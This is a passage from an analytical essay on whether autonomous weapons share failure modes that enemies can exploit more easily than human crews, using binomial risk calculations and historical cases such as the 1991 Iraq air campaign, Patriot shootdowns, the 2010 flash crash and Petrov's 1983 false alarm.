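The average number of failures does not show this difference. Suppose an enemy tries the same trick on twenty air defence units, and each has a 20 per cent chance of falling for it. On average the trick fools 20 × 0.2 = 4 units, whether people or machines make the decisions.

If each unit fails independently, the chance that exactly k of them are fooled is

P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8²⁰⁻ᵏ

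where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of twenty. Adding up the results for 15 to 20 units gives 0.00000018, or about two in ten million. If all twenty share a single flaw, the trick fools either all of them or none. The chance that it fools at least 15 is then one in five, about a million times greater.

Real units fall between these extremes. Identical drones may view a decoy from different angles, so it fools only some of them. People with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. The Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned to trust their software's labels, and Iraq's controllers had all watched the same flights along the border.

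Suppose, for human crews, that a shared mistake fools all twenty units 5 per cent of the time. In the other 95 per cent, each crew errs independently with probability q. To keep the overall chance for each unit at 20 per cent,

0.05 + 0.95q = 0.2, so q ≈ 0.158

The average loss is still four units, but the chance of losing at least 15 is now about 5 per cent, and nearly all of that chance comes from the shared mistake.

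| How the units fail | Average fooled | At least one fooled | At least 15 fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4 | 99% | 0.00002% |
| Crews with some shared training | 4 | 97% | 5% |
| Two software designs, ten units each | 4 | 36% | 4% |
| One shared flaw | 4 | 20% | 20% |

A small shared habit is therefore enough to remove most of the protection that comes from people responding differently. As Scharre argues, thousands of people will hardly ever make the same mistake by chance, but military training is partly meant to make people respond alike.

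The table also shows that shared flaws are not always worse. If twenty units defend a city and ten are enough, the danger is losing 15 at once, so the defender should prefer units that fail separately. Identical units are better when a single wrong shot would start a war, as the third column shows. All of them get it right 80 per cent of the time, while a group of twenty independent units almost always includes at least one that is fooled.

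Using two software designs reduces the risk of a mass failure from 20 per cent to 4 per cent, but only if their flaws are unrelated, which is hard to guarantee. In Go, a ring of stones much like the one that had beaten KataGo also beat a program with a different type of neural network.

### Finding a weakness and using it again

The table covers a single attempt, but an enemy can prepare several tricks. If he has ten, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of exposing a shared flaw, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89 per cent. With a captured drone, he can test all ten in private and use only a successful one in battle. He can also expect a trick that works on one drone to work on the other nineteen, whereas he learns much less about other independent human crews by fooling one of them.

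Armed forces cannot capture a copy of an enemy's headquarters staff and test it thousands of times, so they can study it only from outside, as the coalition did when it listened to Iraqi signals for months. This takes longer than repeated testing and leaves more doubt, but it can still reveal a habit they can exploit. Scharre uses the term "behavioral hacking" for exploiting predictable responses without breaking into a computer, and the drones over Baghdad exploited people's responses in this way.

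The same trick can keep working on fixed software until somebody changes it, whereas the Iraqi radar crews soon changed their response. The months of routine flights before the attack were also hard to repeat, because they depended on the Iraqis expecting no attack. But people do not always notice that they have been fooled. Crews who think the decoy they shot down was a bomber have no reason to respond differently next time.

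Machine learning makes a system's weaknesses harder for both sides to predict. In Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre lists predictability and a lack of robustness among machine learning's unsolved problems. If the designers can't predict how a system will respond, an enemy may need many trials to find a trick that works reliably. But the Marines who hid from DARPA's sensors under a box needed very few, so unpredictability is poor protection.

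### How quickly harm follows

The time that people take to report, check and give orders delays mistakes as well as correct responses, whereas an autonomous group makes both faster. A rough estimate of the damage from a shared error is

wrong attacks = units × attacks per minute × minutes until somebody stops them

If twenty drones each make one attack every two minutes and it takes ten minutes to stop them, they make 20 × 0.5 × 10 = 100 wrong attacks. If each carries only two missiles, they run out after 40. Limits on ammunition, range and flying time therefore reduce the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

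Scharre compares this risk to the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices fell by almost 10 per cent within minutes. An automatic selling program had completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours, and other trading programs reacted to it. Researchers dispute how much each contributed. Exchanges now halt trading in a share when its price falls too fast, and on one day in August 2015 they did so more than 1,000 times. No referee can halt both sides in a war, so each armed force has to build its own limits into its weapons.

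Human deliberation can delay necessary decisions as well as bad ones. On the first night of the air campaign in Iraq, the coalition attacked the national centre and other command centres before most of the air defence network had responded. An autonomous battery might have responded within seconds if its radar could detect an F-117, but it might also have responded just as quickly to the decoy drones.

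### Whether repair is easier

The best reply to Maschmeyer and Scharre is that once engineers have found a software flaw and tested a correction, they can install it in every drone. Retraining thousands of people takes much longer, and people can forget their training or fall back on old habits. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the Patriot shootdowns in both the system and the operators' training, but Pentagon testers still found the training inadequate in 2017.

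The reply is weaker when nobody knows what to correct. The Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series* reports that many technical experts at a symposium in May 2025 admitted that they did not yet fully understand how future autonomous weapons would reach lethal decisions. Retraining may not remove a flaw either, as KataGo's developers found. A rapid update can also spread a new flaw to the whole fleet, and an enemy with access to the update system could do this on purpose.

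Keeping autonomous weapons off the radio would not prevent this entirely. Scharre points out that malicious software can also get in during maintenance, and cutting the radio link takes away the operator's chance to regain control.

A crew can change its own procedure faster than engineers can correct a program, but other crews may not learn the lesson. Organisations can spread such lessons with enough effort. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. It then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE, and by 2003 it had lost only one more submarine, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Scharre doubts that many other forces could match this discipline. Preventing submarine accidents is also easier in one respect than defending against an enemy, who can look for new ways around each fix.

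### Panic and headquarters

Another argument for machines is that software does not panic. Iraqi gunners began their barrage over Baghdad while the radars showed nothing, and staff abandoned a command centre they could still have used. In 2009 the pilots of Air France Flight 447 lost their speed readings and autopilot while the aircraft was flying normally. They then made a series of errors that stalled it, and all 228 people aboard died. Confusing automation contributed to the accident, but a simple rule to hold the aircraft steady would have worked better than the pilots' own reactions.

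However, fear also gives people a reason to stop doing something that is failing. A battery programmed to keep its radar on even under attack would have continued to guide its missiles until a HARM hit it. Whether that would have been better for Iraq depends on how many aircraft the battery could have shot down first, which was probably not many, since F-4Gs were waiting for a steady signal.

Autonomous weapons also don't have to depend on one headquarters, and that dependence was KARI's most obvious weakness. Unlike Iraq's batteries, DARPA's CODE drones were designed to keep working without their commander. But twenty drones with no central controller still have a common weak point if they run the same program, and an enemy could exploit it without bombs.

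An enemy may also be able to choose when the drones start working alone, by jamming their communications. Scharre describes three possible rules for a drone that loses contact. It can attack only targets that a person approved earlier, attack those targets and also defend itself, or attack any new target it finds. Under the third rule, jamming removes supervision, as the bombing of Iraq's command centres did, and the enemy can then offer the drone a decoy. Limiting the drone to approved targets gives the enemy far less to exploit but lets new targets escape.

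*AI and Autonomy in War* (2018), by the American research organisation CNA, argues more broadly that common fears about autonomous weapons ignore how armed forces use them, as part of a larger process for applying force. A false target report would then have to get past planners, commanders and operators before anyone fired. This argument is good for slow strikes on fixed targets. It is less convincing for missile defence, where there may be no time for that process even when commanders and operators are present, as they were in the Patriot batteries. CNA's own list of serious risks also includes operators who trust the technology too much.

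The claim is probably right for large numbers of identical weapons that an enemy can capture and study, especially if the weapons can attack new targets without approval. It is much weaker for a few machines with narrow tasks and limited ammunition. KARI also shows that replacing machines with people does not help much if the people all wait for orders from the same headquarters.

### Predictable officers

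Scharre's argument that people are harder to exploit because they vary works best for an armed force that lets its people act differently. Iraq took much of its doctrine, training and equipment from the Soviet Union, and Western forces had spent 40 years preparing to fight the Soviets. According to the U.S. Air Force survey, many aspects of the Iraqi style of war were therefore familiar to coalition pilots and tank crews.

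Russian ground forces still rely heavily on drills. Grau and Bartles (2016), in *The Russian Way of War*, describe commanders of smaller units choosing from a set of rehearsed manoeuvres instead of designing a new plan for each fight. This makes planning faster and easier for inexperienced troops. It also gives an opponent fewer responses to prepare for, though they still have to guess which one the commander will choose.

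China's armed forces have criticised their own officers for lacking initiative. *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (Blasko, 2019) discusses the "five incapables", a slogan about officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Such an officer is likely to wait for orders or stick to the plan, and an enemy could exploit either habit. But the slogan is meant to push officers to improve, and it does not show how many of them have these faults. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is little combat evidence to test it against.

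Rigid hierarchies can also spread lessons across many units, much like a software update. In *Russia's Adaptation Advantage* (2024), Ryan, a retired Australian general, argues that Ukraine has adapted faster at the front, while Russia is slower to learn but better at spreading what it learns. If so, a trick could work against many Russian units for some time before it stopped working against most of them. Against Ukrainian units, it might fail sooner in one place but keep working longer in another.

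Even a strict hierarchy leaves some room for judgement. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was required to report an attack to his superiors. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction instead. He was right, as sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors.

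One officer's decision does not show what most Soviet officers would have done, and Petrov's superiors might also have recognised the error. In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket set off a similar alarm in Russia. The warning reached President Yeltsin, who discussed it with his commanders, and the extra layers of command gave them time to learn that the rocket was harmless. A program that followed the Soviet reporting rule would have passed on the false alarm in 1983, and again whenever sunlight struck the clouds in the same way.
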